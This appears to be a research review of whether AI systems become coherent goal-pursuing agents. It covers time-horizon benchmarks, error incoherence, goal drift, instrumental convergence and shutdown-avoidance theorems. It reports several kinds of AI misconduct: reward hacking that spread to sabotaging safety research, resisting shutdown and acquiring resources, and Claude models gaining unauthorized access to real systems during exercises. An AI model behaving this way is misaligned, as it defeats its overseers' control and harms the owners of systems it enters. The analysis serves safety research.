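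In both studies, preferences had little consistent effect on how well the models worked. They did affect behaviour when the task was to judge the ranked items themselves, as in giving donation advice. This can matter a great deal if many people take the advice, so unintended preferences can be harmful even if a model won't work harder for them. But a crisp goal, in the sense used in this debate, would influence the choice of means in every kind of task. The elicited rankings have not been shown to do this in the models tested so far, all of which are older than the strongest systems of late 2026.

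### Training a model to satisfy the axioms

Developers can train for consistency directly instead of waiting for it to emerge. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes measuring a model's violations of the axioms and penalizing them in training. The method needs no human ratings or correct answers, because a computer can generate the choice problems and check the model's responses against one another.

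For beliefs, the penalty is the largest guaranteed profit that a bettor could make per dollar staked. The person who gave a coin a 60 percent chance of heads and a 70 percent chance of tails has a penalty of 0.15, because a bettor who stakes 50 cents against each result at those prices gains 15 cents however the coin lands. Training could reduce the penalty to zero by moving the two numbers to 45 and 55 percent, or equally to 90 and 10, because the penalty depends only on whether they add up to 100 percent.

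Andrews uses shopping problems to test whether a model's preferences are consistent. Suppose a model has $10 to spend when apples cost $2 and pears $1, and buys four apples and two pears. The prices then swap, and it buys two apples and four pears. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8. No utility function that favours having more fruit makes both purchases optimal. One standard index measures how far the budgets would have to shrink before the contradiction disappeared. Here they would have to shrink to 80 percent, so the penalty is 0.2. A third penalty tests whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can together explain a series of investments.

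These penalties rest on theorems showing that a model's answers satisfy the relevant conditions exactly when some utility function or set of probabilities explains all of them. If the answers satisfy those conditions, no further test of the same answers could find them irrational by that standard. But the theorems don't specify which function it is. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom with terrible beliefs and aims, so developers would still need other training to determine what it pursues.

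An experiment by Buchanan and Foster illustrates this freedom. They trained two copies of the smaller Llama 3.1 towards different attitudes to risk, using the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is a portfolio's expected return in percent, σ is its standard deviation and β is the aversion to risk. One copy had a target β of 0.0001 and the other a target of 0.0045. Consider a safe portfolio with a return of 8 and a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one with 12 and 40. At the lower β, the safe portfolio is worth 7.98 and the risky one 11.83. At the higher β, they are worth 7.26 and 4.15, so the two copies should make opposite choices. On new problems, both came very close to their targets. Their transitivity scores were 1.000 and 0.958, and both treated identical options far more evenly than the original model did. The two copies therefore had similarly crisp behaviour in this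 domain but different objectives.

Andrews recommends giving a language model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions and checking consistency only within that role, since different roles need not agree. A model trained this way could satisfy the axioms both as a shopper and as an investor while pursuing unrelated goals in each role.

Andrews proves results about the penalties but doesn't train a model with them, so nobody yet knows how far consistency learned on invented problems would carry over to other problems. The penalties also apply to a model's answers, and Zhou and Ackerman's models gave very consistent answers that had no detectable effect on the models' work. Developers could run the same writing competition before and after such training to see whether making a model's ranking more consistent also makes the model work for what it ranks higher.

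## Whether language models stay consistent over long tasks

A model's preference can't guide a long project if the model loses track of what it is doing. To measure how well models keep track, researchers mostly rely on an indirect measure, the length of the tasks models can finish.

### Tasks that take a person a week

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon isn't how long the model works, since models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

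In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that its successor, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, and its November results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

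Language models' performance on long tasks is the best current evidence for the view that capable systems converge on one kind of agent. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. Suppose such a task takes 1,000 steps and any uncorrected slip ruins it. A model that never corrected its slips could make them on at most about 0.07 percent of steps and still succeed half the time (0.9993^1000 ≈ 0.5). To succeed as often, a model that slips more must notice its mistakes and return to the task, which is what Soares means by "wanting".

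The horizons are imprecise. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the human times in the new set are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation tried. Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and half-hour tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

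Horizons on everyday work look far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, whereas extrapolations from METR's benchmark give roughly nine hours and six. But a model can fail at messy work while still pursuing the same goal, because it may lack knowledge of what its employer would count as success. METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, which looks more like poor judgment than a change of goal.

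METR's older results for GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, also suggest that random slips were not the main reason it failed. METR gives a model six attempts at each task. If each attempt at a task near the horizon had an independent 50 percent chance of success, all six attempts would have the same result on only about 3 percent of these tasks. But on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so its success depended largely on the task.

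### Splitting error into bias and variance

A model that fails a task six times might make the same mistake each time or six different ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the difference in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Their study grew out of Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey, in which one group ranked animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence and a separate group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

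The researchers gave the same model the same question at least 30 times in most tests, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the spread of its answers around their average. Error incoherence is the total variance over all the questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model repeats the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

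Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about safety-related behaviour such as self-preservation. For each attempt at a software repair, the researchers recorded which of the task's automatic tests it passed.

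Error incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions, in every setting. Task difficulty doesn't fully explain this, although one commenter in the LessWrong discussion called the result trivially obvious because harder tasks take longer and lead to more blunders. When Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into those longer and those shorter than the median, the longer attempts had clearly higher error incoherence, even though the two groups were about equally accurate. Length may still be a symptom rather than a cause, because a model that has become confused probably writes more before it answers.

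Asking a model to reason for longer slightly lowered error incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more room to catch mistakes. Averaging several answers lowered it more. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. But an agent can't use averaging for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

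The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, their incoherence was about the same or higher, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

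### A nearly perfect system with a high score

Error incoherence concerns only the errors that remain, and a system may have very few. Take one automatic test of a repaired program, which a model passes with probability p. A pass counts as 1, a failure as 0, and the target is 1. Then:

bias² = (1 − p)²
variance = p(1 − p)
error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p
error incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

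For a single test, then, error incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that passes 999 times in 1,000 scores 0.999, almost the maximum, and a model that never passes scores 0.

With several tests, error incoherence depends on how the failures are distributed. A model that always passes one test and never passes another has an error incoherence of 0, while a model that passes each test half the time has the same average pass rate but an error incoherence of 0.5. The rise on longer software tasks therefore shows that a larger share of the models' failures were on tests they sometimes passed. It does not show that they pursued their goals less effectively than a model with a lower score.

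*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* makes the same point with a model that has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but that is no reason to think it won't pursue harmful goals coherently. The measure also depends on what the investigator records. A burglar who always steals the same painting but enters through a different window each time looks inconsistent only if the investigator records the windows. One commenter pointed out that good play in some games requires random moves, so an excellent player would look incoherent to anyone comparing its moves across games.

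### What the critics and the researchers agreed on

One of the researchers replied in the discussion that "coherence" had been a confusing name and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, meaning whether a model's errors match when it repeats a task. The study had not examined how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within one attempt fit together. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. The revised paper uses the term "error incoherence" throughout.

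Hägele and colleagues still share Sohl-Dickstein's expectation that AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI meant to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Part of their reasoning is that a language model is a dynamical system, one whose state changes step by step under fixed rules, and that almost no possible systems of this kind optimize anything. According to the critique, almost none of them produce grammatical English either, and developers don't pick systems at random but train them, with great effort, to finish long tasks.

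A commenter who defended the study gave a better reason to take the prediction seriously. If training produced a very capable planner with the wrong goal, it would usually take the action that best served that goal, so its failures should look alike. Failures that vary from one attempt to the next are therefore some evidence against such a planner. The critic replied that a deceptive system would behave well while researchers were measuring it, so the few errors it made could all be random.

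A wrong goal was also unlikely to appear in these tests. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives suited their tasks, and say that bias may come to dominate as models improve if an objective is badly specified. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle whether the conclusion is true, even if one accepts the definition of coherence. That criticism of the forecast is fair, but the finding about length is well supported for the 2025 models tested.

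One commenter in the dispute usefully distinguished relative from absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is how much the system can bring together for one task. Cramming a textbook raises a person's absolute coherence because they can solve more problems, but it lowers their relative coherence because the new theorems have little connection with the rest of what they know.

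Given this distinction, the time horizon results and the survey don't conflict. Time horizons show absolute coherence rising quickly, while the people surveyed were probably judging something closer to relative coherence. Absolute coherence matters more for how dangerous a system is. Another commenter noted that a somewhat disorganized agent can permanently overpower a well-organized one if it is capable enough, and may gain more by acting than by becoming better organized. Relative coherence also matters for the claim that agency becomes sharply definable, because a system whose parts work toward different goals has no single exact goal, however much it achieves.

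### Holding a goal under pressure

Goal drift is a model's gradual departure from an assigned goal. Finishing a task shows that a model kept to its goal when there was little pressure to abandon it, so researchers test for drift by adding such pressure. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues had models trade stocks in a simulation, giving them a goal at the start and introducing competing aims along the way. Every model drifted to some degree, but the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) in the hardest version.

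In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in the same simulation. The models mostly resisted direct pressure, but many drifted when the researchers started them partway through and presented the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted as their own. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. The wording of the prompt affected how much the models drifted, and a model's skill at putting its developer's instructions above a user's did not reliably predict whether it would resist drift.

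A model with a firmly stored goal of its own should have detected that the trades in the record didn't serve that goal. These models seem instead to have inferred what they were doing partly from the text they were given, including what they had apparently done so far. A model could therefore stay on course for a week because its instructions and notes keep restating the goal. An investigator could tell forgetting from a change of goal by repeating the original instruction just before an important decision and checking whether the drift stops.

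Another 2026 study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal and colleagues, examined a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. The model had to reach a target square in a grid with obstacles, and the researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones. It did worse as the grids became harder, but about as well when they altered a grid without changing its difficulty. Probes of the kind used on the Sokoban player recovered a rough map from the model's internal activity, with approximate positions for the model and the target. The model's moves broadly fitted this map, so some moves that looked aimless made sense given where the map placed the target.

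As the model reasoned in writing, its internal activity held less information about the overall layout and more about the next move. The study gives some evidence of sharply defined structure in a language model, since researchers could find something like a world model and a target in it. But the researchers had chosen the target, and the model's map of the layout was coarse.

### One goal, or a different one in each setting

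The evidence so far doesn't show whether anything common underlies the two goals when a model holds one throughout a programming task and another throughout a conversation. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, reports an experiment that bears directly on this question. Reward hacking is getting a high score by cheating, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on programming tasks that came from Anthropic's real training and on which the tricks worked.

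The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, and when asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Separate programming habits should not have spread like this, so the training must have strengthened something more general.

The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chat. Afterwards the model behaved well in tests that looked like chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it used tools. Its behaviour was now split roughly where the safety training had stopped. More varied safety training reduced the problem. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also reduced it, since the model then kept cheating without becoming malicious elsewhere. How far a disposition spread thus depended on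 the range of the training and on how the training presented the behaviour. The pressure to score well did not determine either of these.

A goal could also become uniform because the model protects it. Apollo Research, a safety organization, reported in October 2026 that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect later models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. This is the closest example in this section to an aim that reaches beyond the current task, and it resembles Omohundro's prediction that systems will guard their utility functions. But the reasoning was occasional, and a model that is only guessing what its developers want might guess differently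 in different settings.

Developers have found it difficult to give a model a single character. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If one goal governed everything Claude did, changing that goal should have changed its behaviour everywhere. Such piecemeal changes are what one would expect if Claude were a kludge.

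Someone who believes the model has a single underlying goal can answer that the training changed only surface habits. If so, the goal should still produce a common pattern of behavior in contexts the training didn't reach. A researcher could look for this pattern by offering the same prize in a chat, a programming task and a negotiation, then checking whether the model works for it in all three.

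## Consistent pursuit of means without a fixed final goal

A model that pursues different goals in a chat, a programming task and a negotiation may still pursue them all in the same way, for example by gathering information first, keeping its options open and looking for a way round each obstacle. This suggests a position between the two sides of the debate, that optimization pressure sharpens how a system pursues its goals but leaves its final goals vague. A simple case is the bettors who should all stake a fifth of their wealth, whether they are saving for a hospital or for racehorses.

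### What most goals have in common

Omohundro's list of AI drives was an early version of this idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis, in 2012. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that later writers added keeping options open.

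*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves part of the thesis for an idealized agent. The agent moves among a finite number of states, always knows which one it is in, and follows an optimal policy, meaning one that earns as much reward as possible. The main result covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Suppose one choice leads to a set of possible long-run outcomes, and another leads to a separate set that contains a copy of the first plus other outcomes. Then, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

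Suppose an agent can go left to reach one end state, or go right and choose among three others. The rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The 10 is on the left in 6 of them, so going right is best in the other 18.

The theorem has a worrying application to shutdown. A robot that has been switched off stays in one state forever, while a running robot can still reach many others, so under most reward functions it is best to avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state. Staying alive is best for the player under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

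"Most" here means most shuffles of the rewards, but developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that trained policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. If Turner's later argument about reward is right, a trained network may not be pursuing its reward at all.

### A new goal every day

If the rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four are on the right, so the best policy goes right with probability 3/4. With 99 states on the right and one on the left, the probability would be 0.99.

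If the agent gets new rewards every morning, it has no lasting goal. Over 100 days it will finish in each of the four states about 25 times, but it will go right about 75 times. Someone who knew nothing about its goals could therefore predict its first move much better than its destination.

That regularity doesn't make it an agent. A marble that rolled into one of the four states at random would also go right three times in four. To tell them apart, an observer could charge a toll, c, for going right. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent will pay whenever the best reward on the right exceeds the one on the left by more than c. This happens with probability

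3/4 − c + c⁴/4

A toll of 0.25 reduces the share of days on which the agent goes right to about 50 percent, and a toll of 0.5 reduces it to about 27 percent. The toll has no effect on the marble, but the agent weighs it against what it wants that day. The agent's behaviour is therefore sharply defined within each day, even though its goal doesn't last.

The toll also shows a weakness in the prediction, since an agent can have a reason to go right in most cases and still go left most of the time if the toll for going right is high enough. *The Veto Variable* concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

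The agent must also look ahead. If it cared only about the reward at its next step, it would be equally likely to go either way, since each direction begins with a single state. The result also depends on what the agent can care about. Suppose there are three routes to the end state on the left, and one to each state on the right. An agent that cares only about where it finishes still goes right three days in four. If it also cares about the route, and assigns an independent value to each of the six journeys, it goes right only half the time. The example of the twitching robot relied on the same freedom to value routes, since the robot's utility function ranged over whole histories.

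### What random desires do and don't predict

Bostrom reasons that if something would help an agent, the agent will pursue it. Gallow objects to this step in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many ends, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time and the risk of failure. Thorstad (2026) adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that arguments for catastrophe need a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

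Gallow tests the thesis on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia can care about any detail of an outcome, including how Sia brought it about. In a single choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. For example, Sia is as likely to prefer dancing the Macarena as seizing the power station.

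With more options or later choices, Gallow does find three tendencies. One is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, at least if the strengths of her desires follow a bell curve. Suppose one act has a certain result, and two others each lead to one of two further results, decided by a coin toss. The certain act has about a 37 percent chance of being the best of the three, compared with 32 percent for each of the others, because averaging two results makes an extreme value less likely. This tendency works against some of Bostrom's examples, such as making herself more intelligent, because Sia can't easily predict what she would do afterward.

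Sia also tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for a different one tomorrow, and so on for many days, she will very probably wait, since only one of many prizes is available today. This is much the same as the tendency to go right.

But a tendency to keep choices open can conflict with survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of the plans open to her begin with pulling the trigger, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Whether keeping options open leads an agent to protect itself depends on the situation, and Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources or technology.

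Gallow's third tendency is toward keeping her desires unchanged, which matters a good deal for an agent with a new goal each day.

### When one position offers more power than another

Tarsney (2025) defends more of the original thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, a random expected utility maximizer is more likely to choose it. If it also lets the agent shift probability toward any outcome it likes, beyond what the other allows, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Money and computing power may come close to giving this advantage, because they help with nearly everything.

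Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. One could then compare how wide the two ranges are, regardless of which outcomes they contain. The choice between left and right is of this type, and Tarsney's general result for it guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the wider range. Sometimes the extra width is worth nothing:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
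|---|---|---|---|
| Going up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Going down, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Going down, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Agents with random preferences split evenly between going up and going down, even though going down offers two options and going up offers only one. This is because an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it has the opposite preference.

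Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid it, instead of having a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where it has a 1/2 chance of getting it instead of 1/3. We can't predict which position random agents will favour without knowing which type of agent is more common.

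The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer could do better than to have it, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be most informative about systems with a good chance of gaining such power. It is much less informative about systems that face strong rivals, because for them seeking power is risky and requires giving up other things.

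All of this assumes agents that already maximize expected utility, so it can't show that pressure produces such agents. Tarsney is sceptical of the arguments that it does. The left-and-right example needs a weaker assumption, since ranking four certain outcomes is enough for an agent to go right three days in four.

### Whether the goals would go on changing

Tarsney also assumes that agents are certain their goals won't change. The agent with a new goal each day violates this assumption, and Gallow's third tendency shows why that could matter. Suppose Sia can keep her present desires and later choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. She compares three outcomes: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If the values of these outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, there is a two-in-three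 chance that one of the first two is best, so she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them.

An agent whose goal concerns only where it finishes today has no reason to care what its goal will be tomorrow. But if today's goal is to have a forest standing in ten years, replacing that goal tomorrow threatens the outcome. An agent that could prevent the replacement might do so, and would then keep whichever goal it had on the day it gained that ability. Its goal would be stable from then on, but nobody could have deduced that goal from the optimization pressure that made the agent capable.

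*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has. This is a good reason not to call the agent irrational after the change, but it is less helpful for predicting what the agent will do before it. An agent that still wants to protect a forest, and chooses its actions by their effects on the forest, can foresee that abandoning this goal would be bad for the forest.

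A system is therefore most likely to pursue means consistently without a fixed final goal if its goals expire quickly or it can't control how they change. Current language models fit this description fairly well when they work through one assigned task after another. A system with long-range goals and access to its own training would not fit it.

### Means that leave room for other goals

How a system pursues its means may also depend on what they are for. Wentworth and Lorell argued in 2025 that instrumental goals are different in kind from terminal goals, and friendlier. Someone whose only terminal goal is to bake a cake doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But they take care not to smash the eggs while getting cocoa powder, because the cake needs both. An instrumental goal comes with the condition that pursuing it shouldn't spoil the agent's other instrumental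 goals.

In a restaurant, the cake itself becomes a means to the restaurant's success. A chef doesn't know what later customers will order, and other chefs are working nearby, so each has reason to leave plates clean, counters clear and ingredients where the others expect to find them. Suppose that taking every plate in the kitchen would raise the chance of finishing one cake from 95 to 99 percent but ruin four other orders. A chef who cares only about that cake would hoard the plates, but one who cares about the restaurant would share them, because plates are useful for the other orders too and a slightly better chance of finishing one cake isn't worth losing four orders.

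Wentworth and Lorell then suggest building an AI system that has no terminal goal in the usual sense. It would avoid interfering with whatever most goals require, so it would stay out of most people's way and remain open to correction. This is a research proposal with several steps missing. The chefs share because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and as Wentworth and Lorell admit, such a chef might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. Without a shared goal, something else has to determine how to weigh one person's need for counter space against another's. A system that did this consistently would also have a lasting aim of its own, to keep generally useful things available, even if that aim is unusual in form.

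### Whether means can be sharp if ends are not

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, people are instrumentally rational insofar as they adopt suitable means to their ends. So a means requires an end, but the end need not be permanent or the agent's own. For example, the agents in the theorems about world models had goals that somebody else supplied.

The means to an end can be clear even when the end is vague. A traveller who can't decide between the mountains and the sea still needs a passport, but whether to buy boots or a swimsuit depends on the destination. Similarly, pressure to perform well on many tasks would favour a system that always acquires the means those tasks share, but would do little to determine which goal the system would pursue if nobody gave it one.

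Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a related problem for Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means. Sharadin examines accounts based on probability and on fit, and argues that neither supports the dangerous kind of convergence. Almost any account would count the passport as promoting the trip, but power over other people is harder to classify, since it may help with some versions of a vague goal and defeat others.

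A system can also keep pursuing a means after the means has stopped serving the end. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. It pursued keys consistently, but collecting them had become close to a goal in itself. An observer who saw only the key-collecting might think the agent was sensibly preparing to open chests.

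### Models that press on with borrowed tasks

Language models show some evidence of this pattern. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) measured how often language model agents resisted shutdown or acquired resources during tasks, using 168 samples per model. The clearest effect came from making such behaviour necessary to complete the task, which raised its adjusted rate by 15.7 percentage points over a matched baseline. The increase suggests that models sometimes treat these behaviours as means to the assigned task. A model that sought resources for its own purposes would have had a reason to acquire them whether or not the task required it.

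Thorstad is more reassured by models' answers. GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up its research, which is some evidence that it understands the competing considerations. But Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition showed that models' stated preferences can have little effect on how they work. Events in 2026 provided a more direct test.

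In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, the models obtained access and accounts they had not been given, as steps toward solving the exercise.

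Anthropic found that the models tended to misread evidence that the systems around them were real, and to keep trying to solve the exercise even when this could do harm. In the most serious case, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of that case with stronger evidence that it was not, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but acted in much the same way, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped after identifying its surroundings as real, but carried on in most reruns. A third was much less likely to proceed when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized its actions.

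This looks like determined pursuit of an assigned goal. In the most serious case, the model tried and failed to pay for a phone number it needed to register an email address, so it found a free email provider instead. It seems to have treated the failed payment as another obstacle to finishing the exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between copies of a model and no attempts to evade oversight. It also found no single cause in training. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as that training went on, so the incidents don't establish that pressure to finish tasks caused the fault.

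The finding about goals is only as reliable as the methods used to detect them. In July, Anthropic accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation, and later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. The September assessment also used reruns with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. These methods are better than relying on the models' statements alone, but a model with a further aim that the exercise happened to serve could have behaved the same way.

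Some models have pursued ends that nobody assigned to them. Anthropic has also published case studies in which models acted on a motivation of their own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. To show that such a motivation was a lasting goal, researchers would have to find it at work in tasks that don't involve other models or coworkers.
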